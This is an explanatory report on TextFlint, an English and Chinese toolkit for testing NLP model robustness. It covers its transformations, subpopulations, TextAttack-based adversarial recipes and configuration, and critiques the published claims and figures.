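# TextFlint: a toolkit for testing the robustness of English and Chinese language models

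## What TextFlint is and what it was built to measure

TextFlint is an open-source toolkit for testing natural language processing models, the programs that classify text, pick out names in it or answer questions about it. The natural language processing group at Fudan University in Shanghai released it in March 2021. It measures robustness, which is how well a model keeps its performance when the input changes in ways that should not mislead a competent reader. A user supplies a model and a labelled test set. TextFlint rewrites the test items, or selects some of them, and reports how the model's score on the resulting set compares with its score on the original. It covers 12 tasks, in English and Chinese.

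### Why a good test score can mislead

Developers usually judge a model on a held-out test set, labelled examples kept out of training. But these examples tend to come from the same source as the training data and share its quirks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested a version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, meant to spot duplicate questions. It was right on 91.1% of the benchmark's question pairs. It failed on 98% of pairs in which the two questions differed only in the words "before" and "after", such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?"

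TextFlint's standard example is a line from a restaurant review, "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries." The task is aspect-based sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral about one named aspect, here the burgers. The correct answer is "positive", but a model could give it without connecting any word to the burgers, because the whole sentence is praise. Changing the line to "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" makes the correct answer "negative", and a model that relies on the description of the fries will get it wrong.

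The example comes from Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*; three of the six authors later worked on TextFlint. They checked how often this loophole occurs in the usual benchmark, a set of laptop and restaurant reviews from 2014. In 79.6% of the restaurant test items and 83.9% of the laptop items, every aspect in the sentence has the same sentiment. They then trained a classifier that could not do the task even in principle, because it was never told which aspect the question was about. It scored 80.62% on the restaurant test, about six points below the best of the eight proper models, which scored 86.70%.

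Rewriting the items widened the gap between the two models' scores. When Xing and colleagues gave credit only if a model got the original and all its rewritten versions right, the aspect-blind classifier fell to 10.89% and the best model to 59.29%. The best model also fell 23 points, to 63.93%, on 122 unaltered restaurant items where the target's sentiment already differed from that of every other aspect. That sample is small, and those sentences may be harder for other reasons, but clumsy rewriting can't easily explain a drop on unaltered text.

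### Three ways of testing

A transformation is a rule that rewrites a test item and supplies its correct label without consulting the model under test. One transformation reverses the opinion of the burgers, which flips the label. Another makes the fries soggy but keeps the burgers tasty, so the label should stay "positive". A third only adds typing errors, as in "Tatsy burgers, and cripsy fries", and the label should again stay "positive". TextFlint's designers call the third a universal transformation because it makes sense for most tasks. The first two are task-specific transformations, which depend on one task and its labels. The toolkit has 20 universal transformations and 60 task-specific ones.

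All of this depends on label validity, meaning whether the label attached to the rewritten item is still the correct answer. If a rewrite makes the sentence so unclear that a careful person would hesitate, a lower score is weak evidence about the model.

A subpopulation avoids that worry because it is a subset of the unchanged test set, so the original labels still hold. The subset is chosen by an attribute such as length or the presence of gendered words. Testing on it shows whether a model with a decent average score does badly on that group of inputs.

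An adversarial attack searches for a change to the input that makes one particular model fail, using that model's outputs to guide the search. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) breaks any such attack into four parts. A transformation proposes changes, such as swapping a word for a near-synonym. Constraints reject changes that stray too far from the original, for example in grammar or meaning. A goal function determines whether the model's output counts as a failure. A search method queries the model repeatedly and keeps the most promising candidates. In the paper's opening example, replacing "perfect" with "spotless" in a line praising an actor makes a BERT-based classifier label the review negative with 100% confidence.

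The difference between attacks and ordinary transformations matters when comparing models. A transformed test set is fixed, so any number of models can be tested on it. Because an attack adapts sentences to the model it targets, two models will usually be tested on different sentences.

### Accuracy, F1 and percentage points

Accuracy is the share of items that a model labels correctly. It works poorly where one answer dominates, as in named entity recognition (marking the names in a text and sorting them into types such as person, place and organisation), because most words are not names at all. Researchers there use F1, which combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of the model's marked names that are right, and recall, R, is the share of the true names that it found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

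F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either one is low. A model therefore cannot get a good F1 by marking everything or by marking only one safe case.

For tasks with several classes, macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. It can differ greatly from accuracy. The restaurant test set that Xing and colleagues used has 728 positive items, 196 negative and 196 neutral, so a program that always answered "positive" would have an accuracy of 65%. Its F1 would be about 79% for the positive class and zero for the other two, and its macro-F1 would be 26%. When a model's macro-F1 is well below its accuracy, the usual reason is weak performance on the rarer classes.

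Xing and colleagues report in their abstract that accuracy fell by as much as 69.73%. That figure is the aspect-blind classifier's drop from 80.62% to 10.89%, which is 69.73 percentage points, or 86% of its original accuracy. Differences in this report are in percentage points unless described as relative.

### The tools that already existed

All three ways of testing existed before March 2021. Ma's *NLP Augmentation* (2019), a library usually known as NLPAug, generated copies of text with typing errors or synonyms added, mainly to enlarge training sets. *Errudite* (Wu and colleagues, 2019) supported error analysis by letting users test a hunch about why a model fails by automatically rewriting the relevant examples.

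CheckList, the tool that Ribeiro and colleagues presented in *Beyond Accuracy*, came closer to what TextFlint does. It gives the tester a grid of language capabilities, such as negation, and types of test. In one type, an edit should not change the answer (a new city name should not change the sentiment of a complaint to an airline). In another, the edit should change the answer in a known direction. TextFlint calls such edits transformations. CheckList also builds new test sentences from templates. In the paper's user study, practitioners who had the tool found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

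Two attack frameworks already existed. TextAttack offered 16 attacks from the literature in a common format. OpenAttack offered 15, at the level of characters, words and sentences, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), and it supported Chinese as well as English. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) reports that both frameworks support the two languages. TextFlint was therefore not the first toolkit to support Chinese.

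*Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) appeared in January 2021, two months before TextFlint. It argued that each existing tool supported only some kinds of test, so anyone who wanted a broad evaluation had to combine several. The Robustness Gym toolkit put four kinds under one interface: subpopulations, transformations, adversarial attacks and ready-made evaluation sets. The paper also reported that only 6% of 3,301 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in September 2020 came with any evaluation information. The toolkit therefore produced standard reports that could go straight into a paper's appendix.

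### What TextFlint's authors claimed to add

In the conference paper *TextFlint*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) claim three advances, which they call integrity, acceptability and analyzability. By integrity they mean that the package is complete, with attacks, subpopulations, 80 transformations and thousands of combinations of those transformations. Acceptability means that each transformation is based on linguistics and that human raters judged the output natural and grammatical. Analyzability refers to a standard report that breaks down a model's weaknesses by linguistic category, and to extra training data that targets those weaknesses.

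The first claim is the best supported, because sixty transformations designed around the labels of particular tasks went well beyond what the general-purpose tools had. The second is partly right. Human checking across a whole toolkit was new, but two judges had already inspected every rewritten review in Xing and colleagues' test set. Those judges checked the sentiment of each aspect as well as the fluency, while TextFlint's raters scored only plausibility and grammaticality. The third claim looks weak because Robustness Gym already had a standard report.

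Wang and colleagues write that TextFlint "completely differs" from Robustness Gym, which they describe as "a simple aggregation of APIs of various tools", meaning a wrapper around other people's software, including CheckList and TextAttack. They add that some Robustness Gym functions require users to define patterns by hand, whereas TextFlint users only need to change a configuration file.

This is partly true. Robustness Gym did borrow many of its transformations and attacks, and in one of Goel and colleagues' own examples the user types in the pronouns to search for. But "completely" is an overstatement. The two toolkits share three kinds of test, and TextFlint's own attack module consists of 16 recipes built on TextAttack, which is the kind of aggregation Wang and colleagues object to. Robustness Gym was also more than a wrapper, since it had its own machinery for storing intermediate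 results and for versioning and sharing test suites, and Goel and colleagues devised five new subpopulations for summarization alone. Wang and colleagues also complain more broadly that similar tools test only general abilities, which is fair for transformations but not for subpopulations, as the summarization ones show.

It is more defensible to say that TextFlint covered transformations in more depth, while Robustness Gym was broader and put more emphasis on choosing which test to run next. Someone choosing between them in 2021 would have had reasons to want both.

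### Two papers and the headline counts

Two papers with the same title describe TextFlint, so later work cites the software sometimes as Gui et al. and sometimes as Wang et al. The longer paper is a preprint from March 2021, revised that May, whose first author is Tao Gui. The shorter one, at nine pages, appeared in August 2021 among the system demonstrations at the ACL-IJCNLP conference. Its first two authors, Xiao Wang and Qin Liu, contributed equally.

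The long paper has most of the evidence. It includes results tables for five tasks, for three commercial services and for models retrained on transformed data, while the short paper includes the full results table only for aspect-based sentiment analysis. Their figures do not always agree. For example, the long paper reports that human raters scored about 50,000 texts, and the short paper reports 100,000. The long paper also lists Robustness Gym among several "similar" tools with stated shortcomings, and does not use the phrase "completely differs".

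Wang and colleagues produced 6,903 transformed datasets from 24 source datasets across the 12 tasks, and tested 95 models in more than 67,000 evaluations. They also write of "hundreds of models", perhaps counting a model again each time they trained it on a new dataset. Almost every model lost a significant part of its score.

It would be easy to read those numbers as 95 models each facing 6,903 datasets. The arithmetic rules that out:

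- 95 models × 6,903 datasets = 655,785 evaluations, or about 656,000
- 67,000 evaluations ÷ 95 models ≈ 705 evaluations per model
- 67,000 evaluations ÷ 6,903 datasets ≈ 10 models per dataset

So the team ran about a tenth of the possible pairings of models and datasets. That is reasonable, since a program that divides Chinese text into words cannot be tested on answering English questions. Ten models per dataset is also consistent with the long paper's main results tables, which list eight or ten models for each task. The 67,000 evaluations therefore compare models within each task and do not produce a single ranking of all 95.

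TextFlint has 20 universal transformations and an average of five task-specific ones per task, so applying each one once to the 24 source datasets would yield only about 600 of the 6,903 transformed versions. The other nine-tenths presumably come from combining transformations or from using the same one at different settings. The long paper tabulates only two combinations, one for named entity recognition and one for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). Most of the individual results in print therefore concern single transformations, which are a small part of the total.

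## Setting up a run, selecting subpopulations and using adversarial attacks

A TextFlint run needs a labelled test set and a configuration file that lists the tests, and some runs also need the model. The software has three layers. The input layer loads these materials, the generation layer produces the new test items, and the report layer compares the scores.

### One item's path through the software

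*Unified Multilingual Robustness Evaluation Toolkit for Natural Language Processing*, TextFlint's package page, has a worked example that includes the sentence "Titanic is my favorite movie." The input file stores this example as one line of JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, with the text under the key "x", the label "pos" under the key "y", and an identifying number. TextFlint also accepts CSV files and can download public datasets through Hugging Face's software library.

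A component named Dataset loads the file and turns each line into a Sample. The Sample format exists because items differ between tasks. A sentiment item has one text and one label, an inference item has two texts, and a named entity item needs a label for every word. A Sample splits the item into fields and offers the same basic operations on all of them, such as dividing a text into words or replacing the word at a given position. It also records which words must not be changed, for example because an earlier transformation has already changed them.

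The generation layer then applies each transformation to each Sample. Keyboard, which imitates typing errors, changes the sentence to "Titanic is my favorite m0vie." and leaves the label unchanged. TextFlint saves the transformed items in trans_Keyboard_2.json and the originals in ori_Keyboard_2.json. Both versions of an item have the same ID number, so a user can compare them. The "2" in the file names is the number of items successfully transformed.

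If a transformation cannot change an item, TextFlint's generation code leaves that item out of both the original and the transformed files. A review that mentions no numbers, for instance, is left out of a test that changes numbers. Each transformation therefore has its own original score. In Wang and colleagues' inference results, BERT-base's original score is 85.10% on the items where SwapAnt could replace a word with its opposite, but 82.97% on the items where NumWord could change a number. Calculating a drop by hand therefore requires the original score on the same items, not the model's score on the full test set.

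### The configuration file

Wang and colleagues give a sample configuration for sentiment analysis. The model is TextCNN, a small neural network that classifies sentences.

| Setting | Value in the example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| task | SA | Selects sentiment analysis and the transformations that TextFlint allows for it |
| out_dir | ./DATA/ | Names the folder for the original and transformed items |
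| flint_model | ./textcnn_model.py | Points to the Python file that contains the model |
| trans_methods | "Ocr", then an inner list of "InsertAdv" and "SwapNamedEnt" | Lists the transformations to run |
| trans_config | trans_p = 0.3 for Ocr | Sets the strength of a transformation |

Ocr imitates the errors that scanning software makes, such as reading "like" as "l1ke". InsertAdv puts an adverb before a verb, and SwapNamedEnt replaces a name with another of the same type. (Wang and colleagues call the last two task-specific at this point, but the package page lists both as universal.)

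The inner list is a chain, so TextFlint applies InsertAdv and then SwapNamedEnt to the same text. The example therefore produces two test sets, one with scanning errors and one with both of the other changes. Without the inner brackets, it would produce three test sets with one kind of change in each. For the sentence "Tim Hill plays the captain," the separate transformations might give "Tim Hill calmly plays the captain" and "Adam Reed plays the captain," while the chain might give "Adam Reed calmly plays the captain." A chain is a harder test, but its score alone doesn't show which change lowered the model's performance. Finding that out requires running the single transformations as well.

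The setting trans_p looks like a probability, and in practice it works as a share. Ocr is built on a general word-replacement class, and TextFlint's code for that class computes:

number of words to change = trans_p × number of tokens, rounded down, but at least 1 and at most 10

The Titanic sentence has six tokens, counting words and punctuation marks, so the example's trans_p of 0.3 gives 1.8, which rounds down to one altered word. TextFlint's default for Ocr, 0.2, gives 1.2 and so also alters one word. In a 300-token review, 0.3 would mean 90 altered words, but the upper limit reduces that to 10, or about 3%. The same setting therefore alters a much smaller share of a long text than of a short one, unless the user raises or removes the limit.

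Default strengths also differ between transformations. TextFlint sets trans_p to 0.3 for Typos and 0.2 for Ocr. If a model's performance drops more under Typos than under Ocr at these defaults, that may be because Typos adds more errors. Using the same trans_p for both would make the comparison fairer.

If a configuration file leaves out the list of transformations or subpopulations, TextFlint's configuration code defaults to all those the toolkit allows for the task. An empty subpopulation list turns subpopulations off. TextFlint runs adversarial attacks only if the user supplies a Python file that defines them. By default, it makes at most one new version of each item per transformation, but users can ask for more.

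The random seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices, is 1 by default, so running the same configuration twice should give the same items. But the generation code sets the seed only once, before running all the transformations, so adding or reordering transformations can change the random choices in later ones. Teams comparing models over time would do better to keep the generated files than to regenerate them.

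A user can also give one transformation several settings, and TextFlint makes a separate test set for each. Running Ocr at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would show whether accuracy falls steadily as errors increase or drops sharply at some point. This works only if the texts are long enough for the settings to have different effects and short enough to stay under the limit. For a chain of two transformations, TextFlint makes a test set for every combination of their settings, so three settings for one and two for the other give six test sets.

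### Which steps need the model

A FlintModel is code that the user writes around a model so that TextFlint can send it items and receive predictions in a standard form. It works with any deep learning framework. TextFlint needs a FlintModel to run attacks and produce the robustness report. Within the generation code, only the attack function receives the model; transformations and subpopulations need just the test set.

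Some transformations run other models. BackTrans, for example, paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back. The transformed text doesn't depend on the model under test, so a team needs to generate it only once. A user can also skip the wrapper, generate the files, and score them with an existing evaluation script.

Adversarial attacks can require many more predictions than transformations. Suppose a team has 1,000 test items, ten transformations that apply to every item, and five models. TextFlint generates 10,000 new texts once. Each model labels those and the 1,000 originals, which makes 11,000 predictions per model and 55,000 in all. If a single attack needs 100 queries per item, it requires 100,000 predictions per model and 500,000 in all. The figure of 100 is only illustrative, since the number of queries depends on the attack and the length of the text.

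Fixed files also make it easier to compare models fairly. If two models label the same 1,000 rewritten items, the team can inspect the items that only one model got right. Any badly rewritten items are the same for both models, although one model may still happen to give the expected answer.

After the model makes its predictions, the report layer collects the scores and writes a PDF or LaTeX document. Wang and colleagues' sample report, for BERT-base on named entity recognition, has three charts. A radar chart summarizes the model's linguistic abilities, another chart groups the transformations by linguistic category, and a bar chart shows the result of every test. It is safest to read the bar chart first, because the tests can differ in strength and in the items they cover. The toolkit can also measure text quality automatically, which helps filter out doubtful items.

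### Selecting subpopulations

Wang and colleagues count four general types of subpopulation, while the package page lists eight because it names two slices for each type. The length slices are the shortest and longest fifths of the test set, and the fluency slices are the most and least fluent fifths. The phrase-matching slices are items with negation words and items with question words, and the gender slices are items with male words and items with female words.

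To select a subpopulation by length, TextFlint adds up the words in all of an item's fields. For an inference item, the total includes both the premise and the hypothesis, so an item with a long premise can count as long even if its hypothesis has only four words. TextFlint then sorts the items by this total and selects a fifth of them by default, but users can choose a different portion, such as the longest tenth.

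The fluency slices depend on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. TextFlint uses GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. For a text of N words, the standard definition is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ) )

Here p is the probability the language model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 20 equally likely words. Low perplexity is an imperfect stand-in for fluency, because a well-written sentence about an unusual subject can also have high perplexity.

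Phrase matching is cruder. TextFlint searches the joined text for any word on a list, such as "not" and "no" for negation or "what" and "when" for questions. "She left when the rain stopped" would go into the question slice, although it is not a question. An item with both negation and question words goes into both slices.

The gender slices rely on lists of names and gendered words. TextFlint puts an item in the male or female slice if it matches that gender's list and not the other's. In the published code, the male list includes "gentle", presumably a fragment of "gentleman", so a sentence about a gentle breeze could count as male. The package page gives "father" and "mother" as example words, but neither is in the code's lists of gendered words. The published code may not be the exact version used for the paper's results, so anyone using these slices should read a sample of what they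 contain.

### What the slices showed on MultiNLI

Wang and colleagues tried all eight slices on MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, using the part whose genres of text do not appear in the training data. The figures below are average accuracies for eight models, all versions of BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa or ALBERT.

| Type | Higher-scoring slice | Accuracy (%) | Lower-scoring slice | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
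|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Shortest fifth | 88.14 | Longest fifth | 85.29 | 2.85 |
| Fluency | Most fluent fifth | 86.87 | Least fluent fifth | 86.27 | 0.60 |
| Phrases | Negation words | 88.33 | Question words | 85.36 | 2.97 |
| Gender | Female words only | 87.95 | Male words only | 85.96 | 1.99 |

None of these gaps is large, and the one for fluency is probably noise. This part of MultiNLI has just under 10,000 pairs, so a slice of one fifth has about 2,000. At that size, and with accuracies near 87%, two equally difficult slices could easily differ by two points for any one model. The fluency gap also isn't consistent across models. XLNet-large did slightly better on the less fluent items, and RoBERTa-base scored the same on both. Wang and colleagues also conclude that fluency had no significant effect.

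The length gap looks more reliable. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer texts require a model to process more complex context. In the printed results, seven of the eight models do worse on the longest items, and the exception, XLNet-base, is probably a misprint. Its accuracy appears as 87.45%, which would make the column average 85.63%, not the stated 85.29%. Swapping two digits to make it 84.75% gives the stated average exactly. Two digits were probably also swapped in the column for female words, where XLNet-base's 88.76% should be 86.78%. If so, the averages in the table are right and all eight models do worse on the longest items.

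Even a consistent gap doesn't show that length is the cause. With a transformation, each item is compared with its original version, but two slices contain different items, which may also differ in subject, genre or mix of correct answers. For example, Wang and colleagues take the negation result to mean that models handle negation better than questions. But if pairs containing "not" are more often contradictions, a model could score well by using the word as a clue to the answer, without understanding what it negates. Checking accuracy for each label within the slice would help separate these explanations.

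Wang and colleagues found the gender result surprising because the models did better on the female slice. The gap is more than three points for both versions of BERT but only 0.18 for RoBERTa-large and 0.49 for ALBERT-xxlarge, the two models with the best overall scores. The results table doesn't list the sizes of the gender slices, so it is hard to say how much of the variation between models is due to chance.

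### Replacing names with female names

TextFlint can also test for bias. Its Prejudice transformation replaces people's names with male or female names, or place names with places in a chosen region. It replaces place names by default, so a user who wants to test people's names has to change that setting.

Wang and colleagues replaced names with female names in two tasks, natural language inference and coreference resolution (working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing). Accuracy fell by about 10% for every model they tested, but they don't specify whether that means percentage points or a share of the original accuracy.

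Wang and colleagues present this as a test of gender bias, but they report no matching run with male names. Without that control, the drop could come simply from replacing names. They suggest that the models failed to recognize the female names because the training data lacked them. That might well reflect a bias in the data, but unfamiliar male names could cause just as large a drop. They also don't give results for the location version.

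Two other results weaken an explanation based on gender alone. SwapNamedEnt, which swaps names without regard to gender, also lowered scores on inference. On unaltered text, the models scored about two points higher on items with only female words. Both results suggest that replacing a name lowers scores whatever the name's gender. Neither is conclusive, since SwapNamedEnt also changes places and organisations, and the gender slices contain different items.

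A proper control would be to run the same items twice, once with female names and once with male names that are about as common in the training data. If accuracy fell by 10 points with female names and by 9 with male names, only one point could be due to gender bias. TextFlint has the settings for both runs, but the user would have to match the names for frequency.

Replacing names can also make labels invalid, especially in coreference resolution. If the software changes "John said he was tired" to "Mary said he was tired", a competent reader would take "he" to be someone else. Wang and colleagues describe replacing names but do not mention pronouns, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings. In inference, if the premise and the hypothesis mention the same person, both need the same new name, or the hypothesis may no longer follow from the premise. Reading a few dozen pairs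 from the saved files would reveal either problem.

### Using the attack recipes

TextFlint takes 16 attack recipes from TextAttack, each of which presets a goal, constraints, candidate changes and a search method. The user names a Python file that defines the attacks, and TextFlint runs them against the model on each item. Wang and colleagues note that the attacks require the model's prediction scores, so they would not work on a service that returns only a label.

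Suppose a model labels "Titanic is my favorite movie" as positive with a score of 0.96, and an attack tries to make it choose "negative". A typical search first removes each word in turn to find which one affects the score most, probably "favorite" here. It then tries replacements for that word. The constraints rule out candidates that change the meaning too much or break the grammar, and the model scores the rest. If none of them changes the label, the search keeps the one that lowered the positive score most and moves on to the next word. It stops when the label changes or it runs out of options. Recipes differ at each step, and some change letters instead of replacing whole words.

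The usual result is a success rate, the share of attacked items on which the search found a change that worked. It is tempting to set this beside the drop from a transformation, but an attack keeps trying until something works, whereas a transformation by default makes one attempt without seeing the model's answer. If each candidate change has a probability q of fooling the model, and the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of k candidates succeeds is:

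1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 5% and k at 20, that chance is 64%. If a model starts at 90% accuracy and only the items it gets right are changed, one random change per item would lower its accuracy to about 85.5%, while the attack would lower it to about 32%, even though the model is equally sensitive to each change in both cases. Real candidates are not independent, so the exact numbers will differ, but a search that tries more candidates will still find more failures.

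A success rate therefore depends on the number of queries and the strictness of the constraints as well as on the model. Two models' success rates are comparable only if the recipe, the limits and the starting items are the same. Testing both models on the texts that successfully attacked model A is also unfair to A. It will score zero because the search selected texts that A got wrong, and model B will almost certainly look better, even if it is just as easy to attack directly.

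A chart on the package page shows XLNet's results for transformations, subpopulations and attacks on a set of film reviews. The bars share a scale, but the attack results are comparable only with those of other attacks run under the same limits.

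## Choosing transformations for English tasks

A transformation has to produce a correct label along with the new text. Most of TextFlint's transformations keep the old label, assuming the edit doesn't affect it. Some change the label by a rule, such as "positive" to "negative", and a few assign a new label regardless of the old one. An edit that works for one task can make the label wrong in another, so anyone choosing transformations needs to know what each one does to the text and the label. The paper is vague about some of these effects, and the published code differs from its description in places.

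### The linguistic scheme

Wang and colleagues sort the transformations into four groups taken from linguistics and a fifth based on how models behave.

| Group | What the edits draw on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | How words are built and written | Contraction: "will not" becomes "won't" |
| Paradigmatic relations | Words that could fill the same slot, such as synonyms and opposites | SwapSyn: "He loves NLP" becomes "He likes NLP" |
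| Syntax | Parts of a sentence that a writer can exchange, add or drop without breaking the grammar | InsertClause: "He loves NLP" becomes "He, who was born in China, loves NLP" |
| Pragmatics | How people use language in context | TwitterType: "I love NLP" gains a user name and a link |
| Model-related | Shortcuts that models tend to take | Overlap: "The judges heard the actors resigned" is paired with "The judges heard the actors" |

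The pragmatics group is based mostly on the philosopher H. Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which speakers should be truthful, relevant and clear, and give the right amount of information. Every transformation except Prejudice, which tests for bias by swapping names, is designed to break a maxim. AddSum, for example, gives readers more information than they need by inserting a summary of a film mentioned in a review.

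The scheme is useful as a checklist, since a team whose tests only misspell words can see that it has tested nothing under syntax or pragmatics. The scheme is much less useful for choosing a particular transformation, because it often puts similar edits in different groups. RevTgt, which reverses the opinion about one aspect, is under syntax, while SwapAnt, which also substitutes opposites, is under paradigmatic relations. AddSent and AddSentDiverse both add distracting text, but one breaks the maxim of relevance and the other breaks the maxim of quality (truthfulness).

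The grouping is oddest for three transformations that replace names. TextFlint puts OOV and CrossCategory under syntax and SwapLonger under morphology, but in its code all three are the same program with different word lists. If a model did badly on OOV, a chart organised by these groups would show a weakness in syntax, even though the problem might just be unfamiliar names.

The group also doesn't indicate whether a transformation changes the label. Within syntax, RevTgt reverses it and DoubleDenial ("I love NLP" to "I don't hate NLP") keeps it. So the scheme is mostly a way to classify transformations that already exist. The diagram of the scheme in TextFlint's introductory slides also marks each transformation with its task, or with "character", "word" or "sentence" for the universal ones, and those marks are a better starting point for choosing.

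### Universal transformations

Four of the universal transformations misspell words. Typos inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces a letter at random ("Ireland" to "Irland"). Keyboard imitates hitting the wrong key ("word" to "worf"). SpellingError substitutes a common misspelling ("definitely" to "difinately"), and Ocr confuses characters that look alike ("cat" to "ca+"). Ocr is a natural choice for scanned invoices, and Keyboard for messages typed in a hurry. SpellingError may be the mildest of the four, since common misspellings probably appear in a model's training data.

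All four transformations keep the label. This is safe as long as a reader can recover the original word, but in a short text the label may depend on one word. If "The soup was bland" becomes "The soup was blend", the sentence no longer contains a criticism but is still labeled "negative".

SwapSyn replaces words with synonyms and comes in two versions. One uses WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that groups English words by meaning. The other uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words based on the words that appear near them, and picks a word with similar numbers. Both keep the example's original label. The WordNet version's typical mistake is to choose a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. The embedding version can make a worse mistake by replacing a word with its opposite, because opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences and often have similar numbers.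 The WordNet version is therefore safer for sentiment or inference tasks.

MLMSuggestion hides part of a sentence and fills the gap with a masked language model, which is trained to predict missing words. In Wang and colleagues' example, "This is a good history lesson" becomes "This is a good ___". The model predicts "story", "data set" and "for you", and TextFlint keeps the first two because they belong to the same grammatical category as the original. This filter doesn't check meaning, so "The food was delicious" could become "The food was awful" and still be labelled "positive". MLMSuggestion therefore suits part-of-speech tagging (marking each word as a noun, verb and so on) far better than sentiment analysis.

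BackTrans paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back, and keeps the original label. This is reasonable when the whole text has one label and the translation is good. It is hard to see how the method could work when every word has its own label, since the paraphrase may have different words in a different order.

Three other universal transformations add text and should keep the label. InsertAdv puts an adverb before a verb, AppendIrr adds irrelevant text, and TwitterType makes a sentence look like a social media post, as in "@Smith I love NLP" followed by a link. Wang and colleagues consider all three suitable for most tasks. In natural language inference, though, adding text to the wrong sentence can make the label incorrect. "Tim plays the captain" follows from itself, but "Tim calmly plays the captain" does not follow from it, because the original sentence doesn't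 mention calm. Adding the adverb to the hypothesis therefore makes the "entailment" label wrong, while adding it to the premise would leave the label correct.

Additions also cause problems in named entity recognition, where every new word needs a label. TextFlint's basic operation for inserting words into these items tags each one "O", meaning "outside any name". That label is correct for "calmly", debatable for "@Smith", and wrong for "Paris" in an added irrelevant sentence. TextFlint's return_unk setting can be used to skip transformations whose labels may be unknown, such as those that insert words into named entity items.

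### Reversing opinions in reviews

*Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries* (Xing et al., 2020) introduced RevTgt, RevNon and AddDiff, along with the burgers example. When the burgers are the target, RevTgt changes their description to "terrible", while RevNon changes the description of the fries to "soggy". AddDiff adds more aspects with the opposite sentiment to test whether the model's answer stays the same.

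TextFlint's RevTgt and RevNon reverse opinions, so they need annotations that link each aspect in a review to its opinion words. Xing and colleagues used existing annotations of this kind for the 2014 laptop and restaurant reviews. A company's own reviews usually won't have them, so the company would have to annotate its reviews first.

TextFlint reverses an opinion as follows:

1. If the opinion phrase contains a negation, delete it, so that "not great" becomes "great".
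2. If the opinion is a single word, look up its opposites in WordNet, discard any that would be a different part of speech in the sentence, and pick one of the rest at random.
3. If no opposite is left, put "not" in front of the word.
4. If the opinion has several words and no negation, put "not" in front of the first.

RevTgt reverses the sentiment toward the target aspect and then adjusts the nearest "and" or "but" to fit. If the target is the decor, "The food is good, and the decor is nice" becomes "The food is good, but the decor is nasty".

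The fourth step is cruder than the 2020 method, in which Xing and colleagues put "not" in front of adjectives and verbs and otherwise negated the closest verb. In their example, "The menu changes seasonally" becomes "The menu does not change seasonally". TextFlint's code has a comment about negating the closest verb, but the code puts "not" before the phrase, which could give "The menu not changes seasonally". Xing and colleagues also had annotators repair the sentences they rejected, a step missing from an automatic run.

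TextFlint's RevTgt swaps the labels "positive" and "negative" and leaves "neutral" unchanged, but it also reverses the opinion words of neutral aspects. For example, if a review calls the food "ordinary" and the label is neutral, RevTgt replaces the word with its WordNet antonym, "extraordinary". The new sentence praises the food but is still labeled neutral. Leaving neutral items out of a RevTgt test avoids this problem.

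RevNon keeps the target's label and changes the opinions about the other aspects. It reverses those with the same sentiment as the target and exaggerates the rest by adding a word such as "very". Xing and colleagues give the example "It has great food and a reasonable price, but the service is poor." With the food as the target, the price becomes "unreasonable" and the service "extremely poor", so only the opinion about the food is still positive. RevNon needs a second aspect, which is presumably why Wang and colleagues got only 582 RevNon items from 847 restaurant items.

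Reviewers often use one opinion word for two things, as in "Great food and service", and TextFlint's code for RevNon can mislabel these sentences. If the food is the target, RevNon reverses "great" because it describes the service, without checking whether it also describes the food. The result is "Not great food and service", with the food still labelled "positive". Anyone running RevNon should remove items where the target shares an opinion word with another aspect.

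The other flaw is that the code flips all the positive and negative labels of the remaining aspects, even where it has only exaggerated the sentiment, so the "extremely poor" service is labeled positive. This does no harm if the test covers only the target, but it would if someone reused the other labels to train a model.

AddDiff keeps the existing opinions and adds new ones. Xing and colleagues appended one to three phrases about aspects the review had not mentioned, each with a different sentiment from the target's. TextFlint's example adds complaints about a packed room, drafty seating and bad service to praise for a spicy tuna roll, and the label for the tuna roll stays the same.

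TextFlint takes these phrases from the 2014 training reviews. For each aspect, it finds the shortest phrase that includes the aspect and its opinion words but no other aspect, then groups these phrases by sentiment. The default source is the restaurant reviews, so a team testing on laptops has to change the setting, or TextFlint will add phrases about restaurants to the laptop reviews. A model trained on the 2014 data has already seen the phrases, though in other reviews. AddDiff therefore tests whether the model can ignore familiar opinions about other aspects, which may be easier or harder than ignoring new ones.

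### Replacing and misspelling names

Named entity datasets usually tag the first word of a name B, any further words in it I, and all other words O. In "He works at USTC", the last word has the tag B-ORG, for the beginning of an organisation's name. If a transformation replaces "USTC" with "University of Science and Technology of China", seven words need tags instead of one. TextFlint keeps the original type for the whole replacement, tagging "University" B-ORG and the other six words I-ORG.

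In TextFlint's code, CrossCategory looks up the type of the original name, draws a substitute at random from the list for that type, and keeps the type as the label. An organisation's name is therefore replaced by something listed as an organisation. A reader of the paper might reasonably conclude that an organisation becomes a place and that the label changes to match, because Wang and colleagues write that substitutes come from "a different category" and give the example of "I love NLP" becoming "I love Shanghai".

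The word "cross" must therefore refer to the names on the list. Each line of the file pairs a name with one type, but presumably each name can belong to several, as "Jordan" can be a person or a country. If so, CrossCategory tests whether a model uses the rest of the sentence to decide the type. Such names are a frequent source of errors, according to research cited in *Leveraging Expert Guided Adversarial Augmentation* (2022).

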